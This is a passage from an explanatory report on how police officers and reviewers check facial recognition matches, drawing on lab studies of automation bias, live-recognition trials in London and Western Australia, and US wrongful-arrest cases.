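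Fysh and Bindemann thought the labels might be drawing attention away from the faces. If so, labels should make people worse at telling faces apart, which would lower d′. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they later excluded for misjudging pictures of celebrities. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and were told the answer came from a computer or from another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

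| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion, much as in the worked example, but did not detectably change their sensitivity. Their d′ was slightly lower after "same person", though the difference is within the margin of error, so a small loss of attention is still possible. Volunteers accepted pairs of strangers labelled "same person" about 50% more often than pairs of strangers labelled "different people". They still rejected three-quarters of the strangers labelled "same person".

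The label had the same effect whether volunteers were told it came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. In New York's peer review, colleagues receive a candidate whom a first reviewer has already chosen. If they respond like Howard's volunteers, that choice will bias them towards answering "same" about as strongly as the software's result would.

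Howard and colleagues' labels were right only half the time, so the volunteers would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Real software is much more accurate, and following it often helps. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock therefore based the labels in their experiments on the output of a real algorithm. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people in those experiments became more accurate with the software's help but stayed less accurate than the software alone. Most failed to catch its mistakes, and they also overruled it when it was right.

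Hua and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds, and give a first answer. The participants then learned what a simulated recognition system had concluded and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still more than 13 percentage points below what they would have scored by copying the system every time.

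The system was wrong on six of the 78 pairs. On those pairs, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 31% of the starting level when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had seen them for two or five seconds. Hua and colleagues could not show that time pressure made people accept more of the system's errors, but each condition included only two errors, so they had little chance of detecting such an effect.

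People gave their own answer before seeing the system's, but many abandoned it when the system disagreed. They did this mostly when they were unsure, and about as often when the system was wrong as when it was right. Those who had guessed switched to the system's answer on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Among those who had felt certain, the figure was 6.7% in both cases.

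Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when face masks made the comparison harder. Poor pictures may have the same effect. A grainy image of a hooded figure differs from a photo of a masked face, but both give the reviewer less detail to compare. If so, reviewers rely on the software most with the pictures on which it is least reliable.

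### Scores, rankings and criminal records

Some systems show the reviewer each candidate's similarity score, or details of previous arrests, alongside the faces. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effects of both kinds of information on 149 American adults recruited online. Each participant compared a surveillance picture of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber, and could choose one of them or nobody.

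In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale of one to seven, people rated a face's resemblance to the robber at 4.21 on average when it had a score of 98, and at 3.20 when it had 84. But the scores did not affect whom they accused. Of those who chose someone, about a third picked each candidate.

In the other task, the candidates came with random biographies. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time the information changed people's choices. Of the 84 people who accused someone, 51% picked the man with similar past crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. The man in prison had a perfect alibi, but some participants may have noticed "prison" and missed the date.

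The score task used only white faces and the biography task only Black faces, so the results are not enough to conclude that criminal records sway people's decisions and scores do not. Most participants were white, and they may have found the Black faces harder to tell apart and so relied more on the text. Many were also not paying close attention, since only 21 of the 149 passed the attention check as the researchers had planned it. Still, because the biographical details were random, their effect is hard to explain except as bias.

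Overall, 74% of people chose an innocent man in the score task and 57% did in the biography task. Police reviewers are in the same position whenever the culprit is missing from the gallery. The only right answer then is to reject the whole list, but a reviewer who looks for the best match will always have a candidate to forward.

Fingerprint examiners are trained professionals who have worked with computer-generated candidate lists for much longer than face reviewers have. Itiel Dror and colleagues ran searches on an automated fingerprint system and shuffled the results before passing them to examiners. As Stewart and Kukucka recount, the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. In an earlier experiment, Dror and David Charlton gave examiners prints they had judged before and told them that the suspect had confessed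 or had an alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

The best-known real error of this kind involved Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Oregon. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The computer returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield was fourth. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, and two colleagues who knew of that conclusion agreed. The FBI held him for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to another man.

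The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one on the bag. After seeing details in Mayfield's print, the examiners began to see them in the blurred print from the bag too. Edakoth and colleagues cite the review as a reminder that even accurate systems produce errors when police use them on a large scale. Mayfield was not first on the list, so the ranking alone cannot explain the mistake. The search of a very large database had turned up a very similar print, and the people who checked the first examiner's work already knew his conclusion.

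### From volunteers to police reviewers

Most of the people in the face experiments were students or paid volunteers, but the evidence suggests that police reviewers without specialist training would do no better. In White and colleagues' experiment, passport officers who did the task every day scored the same as students. Practice helps little if nobody tells reviewers when they were wrong, and a police reviewer may never learn whether a candidate was the culprit.

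Training might help more, but the research Stewart and Kukucka cite has found only small and inconsistent benefits. But Edakoth and colleagues mention a finding that inexperienced people became more accurate when told to concentrate on particular facial features. Stewart and Kukucka also say the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

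The objection is stronger for facial examiners and super-recognisers. The examiners in White and colleagues' study beat everyone else by about 20 percentage points. In the studies that Howard and colleagues review, super-recognisers have higher sensitivity than the general population, and on hard comparisons they need more similarity before they say "same". Both traits should reduce wrong identifications. A force that gave all its searches to examiners and super-recognisers could expect fewer errors than the student figures suggest.

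But accurate people can still be swayed by suggestion. The fingerprint examiners were experts, and a list in the wrong order still influenced them. In the only experiment Stewart and Kukucka know of that directly compared how biasing information affects forensic experts and novices, experienced crime scene investigators were affected as much as students. For faces, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) reports that irrelevant context can influence people's judgements. The results leave open whether exceptional ability protects against this, because people who scored high on a common test of face memory were no more accurate in the experiment. A police force that picks its super-recognisers with a single test may therefore not get the people it wants.

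The error rates in these experiments are artificial too. White and colleagues put the right person on half of the lists, while three-quarters of the pairs in Edakoth and colleagues' study showed different people. People adjust to what they usually see, and White and colleagues cite studies in which people overlooked more mismatches when mismatches were rare. On a long police candidate list, by contrast, at most a few of the pictures can be right. That might make reviewers more cautious or lead them to expect one good match per list, and the experiments don't show which.

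Time pressure is another difference. Hua and colleagues' participants saw the faces for ten seconds at most, whereas police can study the result of a retrospective search for hours. The students in White and colleagues' first experiment could look at each list for as long as they liked and still did poorly. Examiners seem to make better use of the time, because in earlier research their advantage was clearest with longer viewing and good pictures. Police can usually give an examiner the time, but the quality of the picture depends on the camera footage.

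These differences make it unwise to apply any single percentage to a police force. The wrong acceptance rates of 21% and 25% came from particular volunteers comparing particular pairs of faces. The direction of the effects is better supported, because labels swayed people in several experiments with different designs and the fingerprint studies found similar effects among professionals. None of the face experiments described here tested police reviewers on their own searches, so the size of the effect in a police station is unknown.

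### When a person and a machine do better together

A person and a machine can do better together if they make different mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes the ideal, in which the person corrects the software's errors and defers to it when the person is wrong. People in the experiments rarely manage this, because they can't tell which of the two is wrong.

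It works better to have the person and the software judge the pair independently, then combine their answers with a formula. Fysh and Bindemann cite an early study by Alice O'Toole and colleagues that reached near-perfect accuracy this way. Hua and colleagues also report that merging independent decisions can give better results than either the person or the algorithm alone.

Signal detection theory shows how much there is to gain. If the errors are independent and the formula gives each judgement its proper weight, then:

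combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Two judges who are each right 84% of the time (a d′ of 2) would together be right about 92% of the time. The gain shrinks when one is much better than the other. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the people were right 65.3% of the time on their own and the system 92.3%. If both are assumed to be unbiased, the formula gives a best combined accuracy of about 93%. People reached only 78.9% by taking the system's advice. Where software is that much better at comparing faces, an ordinary reviewer who looks at the same two pictures can add very little, even under ideal conditions.

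In practice, human and algorithm errors are also not fully independent. Howard and colleagues point out that the same facial features may cause both to make mistakes. A person contributes most by noticing details the software doesn't use. Edakoth and colleagues give scars, marks and tattoos as examples, and these can rule out a candidate even if the rest of the face matches well.

Merino and colleagues found no evidence that anyone merges judgements this way in operational use. Doing so would also be hard to reconcile with the promise that a human makes every decision, because the reviewer's opinion would become one number in a formula that determined whether the faces matched. An identifiable officer could still choose what to do with the result, but police would have made the comparison more accurate by no longer letting a human make the final judgement on it.

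## Live alerts and phone searches in the street

In a live deployment, officers have only the time it takes someone to walk past to check a match. Unlike a reviewer at a desk, they can ask the person who he is, but they have to stop him first, so an innocent passer-by may have to correct the software's mistake himself.

### From the alert to the identity check

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the steps the Metropolitan Police followed in its early trials. The software raised an alert when the similarity score reached 0.55, on a scale from zero to one. An operator in a control room, usually a van, compared the two pictures and decided whether they probably showed the same person. If so, the operator radioed a description to officers nearby, who looked for that person in the crowd.

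The officers then told the person about the alert and asked for a name. Most people showed an identity document. Officers had a mobile fingerprint scanner for those who did not. When people at one deployment refused to use it, officers could arrest them and check their identity at a police station.

Police usually treat the decision to approach someone as the human decision. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), which describes a five-month trial, says that officers review each alert before deciding whether to speak to the person. An alert alone gives them no grounds for an arrest. But the force also describes officers approaching people to verify the alert, which makes the stop part of the check. On that view, the check has worked if officers stop the wrong man, establish who he is and let him go, even though the stop was itself a police decision that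 affected him. Judging the human check therefore requires knowing how often officers reject a wrong alert before they approach anyone.

### What happened to 42 alerts in London

Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019. They joined officers in the control rooms, talked to those in the street and attended the briefings and debriefings. The Met saw a draft of their report and chose not to reply.

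The software produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded one repeat and three alerts that came before officers were in position. They counted a match as correct only if an identity check confirmed it. The table shows the totals from their records for each place.

| Place (two deployments each) | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Person lost in the crowd | Person stopped | Stopped and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
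| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 22 | 8 |

Officers acted on 26 of the 42 alerts (62%), but identity checks confirmed only eight (19%). They therefore believed the software about three times as often as it was confirmed to be right. The true share of correct alerts may be higher than 19%, because nobody checked the people whom officers lost or decided not to stop. But 14 of the 22 people they did stop were the wrong person.

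The human check removed some errors. If all 16 rejected alerts were wrong, officers rejected 16 of 30 wrong alerts, or just over half. If some of the 16 were right, officers rejected a smaller share of the wrong ones. In two of the laboratory studies described earlier, untrained volunteers rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong matches. The comparison is unfair to the police, because the volunteers had better pictures and didn't have to decide before someone walked away. But it gives no reason to expect officers in the street to do better than volunteers at a screen.

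A stricter threshold might have prevented more wrong stops than the officers did. Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert in Soho and Romford. All nine people whom officers wrongly stopped there had scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct matches had scored above 0.60. With a threshold just above 0.60, the police would have avoided all nine wrong stops and missed two people on the watchlist. But there were very few cases, and a threshold chosen after the results are known usually looks better than one chosen in advance.

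### Why officers acted on wrong alerts

Officers at Stratford believed every alert, and all of the alerts were wrong. They first overruled the software midway through the third deployment, when it matched a passer-by to a picture of a much older woman. After that they rejected alerts regularly. Officers using live alerts find out within minutes of a stop whether the match was right, while reviewers at a desk often lack such quick feedback.

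The briefings may have slowed this learning. Commanders told officers never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but at one briefing an officer called the system "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". To avoid losing someone, operators sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the pictures. Every time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators later decided the match was wrong. During the last deployment, the officers in the van adopted a rule to intervene whenever they disagreed.

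In Soho, by the time one operator concluded that a match was probably wrong because the two faces differed in age, his colleague had already left the van and caught the person. The match was the only one confirmed that day. If officers had acted as quickly on the day's other alerts, they would probably have stopped several people by mistake.

The layout of the street also limited how long officers had to think. When they stood close to the cameras, a matched person reached them within seconds of the alert. Standing further away gave the operators longer to compare the pictures but made the officers more likely to lose the person.

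At Romford, officers in the street had phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same moment as the control room. The devices also showed possible matches that scored below the 0.55 threshold. The Met intended the devices as a second check, because an officer could compare the pictures with the actual person. Officers never used them to reject a stop that the control room wanted, but they did make stops that the control room had rejected or was still considering. At the last deployment, street officers made the decisive choice at least five times, and they were right twice and wrong three times.

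A second officer's check reduces stops based on wrong alerts only if both officers must agree to the stop. Suppose each officer accepts 20% of wrong alerts, and their mistakes are independent. If both have to agree, 4% of wrong alerts lead to a stop. If either can act alone, 36% do, nearly twice the 20% with one officer.

In one of the three wrong stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street, where he was visibly distressed. The control room decided that the match was not credible, but the officers had already stopped him.

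### How an alert changes what officers find suspicious

A facial recognition alert shows officers a possible match before any of them has a reason to look at the passer-by, unlike when an officer recognises a wanted man himself. Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes argued in a 2021 study of British trials that officers then act "more akin to intermediaries", according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. In that role, officers interpret a suspicion that started with the computer.

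Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* also reports that officers in that study were more likely to believe alerts with high scores, and that some discounted alerts after a false one. Both reactions are partly reasonable. In Soho and Romford, high scores did go with correct matches. But a single false alert is weak evidence about the next one, and an officer who trusted alerts too readily before it may then reject a correct match without good reason. The study covers much the same period as the 2019 report and shares an author with it, so it helps explain the earlier figures more than it independently confirms them.

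The cameras can also lead police to suspect someone without an alert. At the first Romford deployment, commanders told officers that they could consider an identity check on anyone who avoided the cameras in a way that seemed suspicious. Police made eight arrests that day, and only two came from camera alerts. One person hid their face while passing the cameras, and an officer's handheld device then matched them to someone wanted for a serious offence. But a man who also avoided the cameras argued with officers and received a £90 fine for a public order offence. An officer had photographed him early in the encounter, and his face matched nobody on the watchlist.

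Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, was on his way home from volunteering with a youth outreach group when officers stopped him near London Bridge because of a false alert. He showed them several identity documents, but according to Computer Weekly, they still held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. He challenged the Met's policy, but the High Court upheld it in 2026. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion supporting the technology, welcomed the ruling.

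A wanted person may carry false papers, so officers have some reason to doubt documents, and that reason seems stronger as the software improves. On the Met's figures for 2024–25, the odds that an alert is right are about 207 to 1. Suppose every innocent person can produce several documents in their own name, and one wanted person in a hundred can produce equally convincing ones in a false name. After seeing the documents, an officer relying on these figures would still put the odds at about 2 to 1 that the person is wanted. If only one wanted person in a thousand can produce such documents, the odds become about 5 to 1 that the person is innocent.

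The proportions are invented, but the problem is real. Even a careful officer can discount good evidence of innocence because the software has a good record. The innocent man then has to prove who he is with a fingerprint. The officer, unlike the software, can look at the man again and ask whether he really resembles the picture on the watchlist.

### Wrong alerts per face and per alert

Police usually report errors in live facial recognition as a share of all the faces they scan. By the end of its trial in October 2026, the Western Australia Police Force had scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. It reported an error rate of 0.00065%, but 3.1% of the alerts were wrong.

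The table applies both measures to the Australian trial and two British ones. The figures for the first three months in Australia come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, the railway figures from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, and the Essex figures from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

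| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 0.0002% | 100% |

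The share of faces wrongly flagged measures a passer-by's risk of a mistaken alert, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. The British Transport Police had the lowest error rate per face in the table, yet its only alert at the railway stations was wrong. One alert is too few to establish much, but the likelier explanation is that hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past the cameras. The result does not show that the software was worse there than in Western Australia, where police used the same company's algorithm. An officer who had learned to trust alerts elsewhere would have been wrong to do so at those stations.

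Civil liberties groups in Australia objected to the police's figure, but the measure one of them proposed is also flawed. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the error rate will be known only when the 122 people arrested have been through court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). But a court may acquit someone the software identified correctly, and his measure leaves out anyone police stopped by mistake and released. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, more usefully asks police to publish false alerts as a share of scans and as a share of alerts, along with the interventions that followed and any serious errors found later.

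### Whether officers now reject wrong alerts

Police have a much better case for live recognition than they had in 2019. False alerts fell from 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the technology had led to over 1,400 arrests in London by October 2025, and that police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested. According to the London Assembly motion, there had been over 2,100 arrests by July 2026, with 12 false alerts in 2025, from more than three million faces, and no false arrests.

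The numbers in Wales are smaller. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports 93 arrests since 2017 from more than 150 deployments, and a steep fall in wrong alerts. *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, also from Biometric Update, reports that officers in an immigration trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 scanned about 7,500 faces, intervened twice and made one arrest, with no wrong alerts.

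These figures measure the software and the officers together, so isolating the officers' contribution requires looking at what happened after the wrong alerts.

The Met had ten wrong alerts in the year to September 2025, and eight of the people flagged were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to six of the ten and did not stop the other four. In Western Australia, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers spoke to the person after each of the nine wrong alerts, and that none led to an arrest or a complaint, Infobae reports. In a later pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras, and officers stopped the one person wrongly flagged, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one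 arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

In total, officers approached 16 of the 20 people the software wrongly flagged. They may not have rejected the other four matches either, since officers sometimes lose people in a crowd. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is what one would expect from the laboratory evidence on close look-alikes.

Blanch compared an alert to a member of the public pointing out a suspect, which would also lead an officer to go and ask questions. The comparison fairly defends a short, polite conversation. It gives less support to the claim that officers check every alert before they act, because in all nine cases the error emerged only after officers had approached someone.

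The nine may have another explanation. If an operator rejects an alert on the screen, nobody checks that person's identity, and the force may never record the alert as wrong. The published totals would then leave out the cases in which the human check worked.

Essex Police publish the number of interventions beside the number of alerts, which helps a little. Of their 61 alerts, 57 led to an intervention. By the force's own count, only one alert was wrong, so at least three of the four without an intervention were correct. Officers may have lost those people, decided that a stop was unnecessary or wrongly rejected the match. It is also unclear how the force knew an alert was correct if no officer spoke to the person.

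To show how officers use their judgement, police would have to publish, for every alert, what the officer decided before approaching anyone, whether officers reached the person, and what the identity check found. Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens asked for something close to this in evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2021. They wanted police to monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers depart from the software's advice.

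Such records would still not show whether a rejected alert had been right. A trial with volunteers can show this, because the organisers know who everyone is. Berlin used volunteers for its watchlist, while the Met used real suspects and made arrests. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who compared trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice, argue that the Met's choice limited its trials to measuring how well the system helped police make arrests, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*.

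An audit by the data protection regulator found that the Met does not refresh its officers' training in live facial recognition or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

### Searches by phone

Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, report that officers use phone searches on people who give no name and on those who seem to have given a false one. Merseyside Police put the technology on 125 officers' phones in one area and allow a search only after other reasonable methods have failed. West Midlands Police have begun running searches "in real time" on pictures from officers' body-worn cameras.

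The check should be easier than after a live alert because the person is not about to disappear into a crowd. But the search covers police databases instead of a short watchlist, and the earlier calculations showed that a larger gallery produces more look-alikes at the same threshold.

A wrong result can also make a truthful person appear to be lying. Suppose an officer doubts the name a man has given, and the app returns a look-alike with a different name. The officer now seems to have confirmation that the man lied, and may treat his bank card or a relative who vouches for him as part of the deception. Merseyside's rule that officers try other methods first offers some protection, because it makes them look at such evidence before the app has suggested another name.

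## How an investigative lead becomes the case for an arrest

A detective who gets a name from a retrospective search usually has time to test it. He can check whether the person lives near the scene, where they were on the day of the crime, and whether anything besides their face connects them to it. American police departments generally ask for this in their policies. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) reports that the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", and that Detroit's police adopted a similar rule in September 2019. Wessler is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued police over wrongful arrests and favours banning the technology.

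In practice, the lead often becomes the main evidence. Clare Garvie, who trains defence lawyers on facial recognition, wrote in 2023 for the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers that in many cases a search has been the main or only evidence of the culprit's identity. Most of what the public knows about how this happens comes from lawsuits and journalists, and the police involved often dispute the details or decline to discuss them.

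### From possible match to identification

The simplest way for police to turn a lead into an identification is to compare the suspect's photograph with the one the search returned and agree that they match. In New Jersey in 2019, police arrested Nijeer Parks after a facial recognition search. According to Garvie, the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's picture with Parks's police photograph. Wessler adds that an officer who had seen the suspect before he fled also looked at the result and thought it matched his memory.

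The detective may believe he has checked the match, but he is looking at the same pictures as the reviewer. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, untrained volunteers accepted 67% of true pairs and 21% of the hardest false ones. If detectives do as well, a detective's agreement would raise the chance that the candidate is the culprit from 50% to about 76%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a reviewer has usually accepted the pair already and the detective knows it.

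A name can also sound more certain each time someone passes it on. Between December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed her picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

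In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe what the bank then told the police. Montgomery County learned that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery case. All three counties' suspicions came from that one search. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked alike and did not check where Williams had been. She spent six months in jail. In a letter to Montgomery County's police chief, the ACLU (2026) blamed both the wrong result and the lack of follow-up.

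In the United States, an officer who wants an arrest warrant must persuade a judge or magistrate that there is probable cause. The judge is another human check, but can weigh only what the officer discloses. In an Indiana case that Wessler describes, a detective wrote that he had used software from Clearview AI, a company that collects faces from the internet, to "positively identify" a suspect. The detective had done nothing else to confirm the identification.

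Other applications don't mention the search. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, wrote that he had used investigative tools to find a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and that it matched the man in a bank's video. A judge reading that could not tell that software had chosen the photograph. Prosecutors dropped the case after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to continue, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

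The parties often disagree about whether such wording misled anyone. In Ohio's *State v. Tolbert*, the ACLU argued that a detective had hidden a search and falsely claimed an "identification". A trial judge suppressed evidence, but an appeals court reversed the order in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. Robert Dillon alleges in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) that police left contrary evidence out of the warrant application in his case. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, deny misrepresenting the result that led to Angela Lipps's arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

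### Explaining away contrary evidence

Police who believe they have the culprit may also explain away evidence that they don't. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had an official driving licence in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that someone at the licensing agency might have conspired to supply it, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A second detective found no evidence of a conspiracy and could see from body-camera footage that Killinger and the banned man were different people. The arresting officer has since testified that the arrest required corroboration and that there was none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

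In Alonzo Sawyer's case, police did look for other evidence, and most of it suggested he was innocent. A man had beaten a bus driver near Baltimore in March 2022, and an analyst picked Sawyer from facial recognition search results. Press's *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* describes what followed. Officers searched the house where Sawyer had been staying and found none of the attacker's clothes. His sister-in-law told them that he had been asleep on her couch before the attack and was still there afterwards. The bus driver looked at his photograph in a line-up, ticked "no" and wrote that he was not the man who had assaulted her.

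Police still kept Sawyer in jail, although the victim had firmly said he was not the attacker. They relied on his probation officer, who had not witnessed the attack but had watched the video and signed a statement that the attacker was Sawyer. The probation officer had met Sawyer only twice, both times with Sawyer in a face mask, and had first told police he was not certain. He withdrew the identification after Sawyer's wife drove to his office with photographs of her husband.

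### Why a line-up adds little

Police often put the candidate from a search straight into a photo line-up. They show a witness the candidate's picture among pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers, and ask whether the culprit is there. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States to line-ups of this kind.

A line-up is most useful when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his looks. Suppose they suspect a man because his car was near the scene. If he is innocent, he is no more likely than anyone else to resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks him gives the police a separate reason to suspect him. But if a face search produced his name, he is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit. The witness may then be noticing the same resemblance as the software.

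When a line-up starts from a face search, the fillers make a mistaken identification more likely. Police choose fillers who look like the suspect so that he does not stand out. But the search picked the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, so he will usually be closer than the fillers to what the witness remembers. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells, who studies mistaken identifications, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025). He said police may in effect trick a witness this way, even without realising it.

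A calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence the police lose. Suppose half of suspects are guilty, and witnesses pick 50% of guilty suspects and 10% of ordinary innocent ones. In 100 such cases, witnesses pick 25 of the 50 guilty suspects and five of the 50 innocent ones, so 83% of the people they pick are guilty.

Now suppose that the innocent suspects are look-alikes and that witnesses pick them 40% of the time. They still pick 25 guilty people, but also 20 innocent ones, so only 56% of those picked are guilty. The general formula is:

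probability of guilt after a pick = pG / (pG + (1 − p)I)

Here p is the probability of guilt before the line-up, G is how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect and I is how often they pick an innocent one. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Situation | Ordinary suspect (I = 10%) | Look-alike (I = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of guilt, one witness picks him | 83% | 56% |
| Even chance of guilt, two witnesses pick him | 96% | 61% |
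| 10% chance of guilt, one witness picks him | 36% | 12% |

A second witness helps a lot with an ordinary suspect but hardly at all with a look-alike, because the resemblance can mislead both witnesses. This is true even though the table assumes that they choose independently. The last row matters when the culprit may not be in the gallery. In the earlier example of a first-time offender, the top candidate at the looser threshold had only a 10% chance of being the culprit, and a witness picking him would raise that to only 12%.

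The 40% is an assumption, and the true rate must depend on how close the resemblance is and how well the witness saw the culprit. If witnesses picked look-alikes only 20% of the time, a pick would raise an even chance of guilt to 71%. If they picked look-alikes as often as they picked guilty people, police would learn nothing from a pick.

All of this assumes that police run the line-up fairly, and in Christopher Gatlin's case in Missouri they did not. The victim, a security guard, told officers that a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. The Post reported that he put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man, then became unsure. A detective asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and suggested he cover parts of the photographs with his hands to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. The guard chose Gatlin, and the detective said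 "Okay!"

A judge watched the recording in February 2024 and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. The lead detective said, when asked in court, that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. The St. Louis County police told the Post that they train officers to find independent evidence and that supervisors review such cases.

According to Garvie, New York detectives investigating a theft of socks skipped the line-up and texted a store employee a photo of the software's candidate, asking, "Is this the guy you know from going into your store many times before?" The witness had no other face to choose, and the question suggested the answer. Witnesses misidentified people long before facial recognition, and the Post cites a registry that lists mistaken identifications in 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total.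 But a face search puts look-alikes in front of witnesses far more often than chance would.

### What the Washington Post found in police records

The Post's investigation covered more than the few famous cases. Its reporters used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 American police departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments lacked the detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match, which left 23 departments with detailed records.

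Fifteen of the 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people the software suggested despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". According to the reporters' summary of *Arrested by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards, police often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a line-up.

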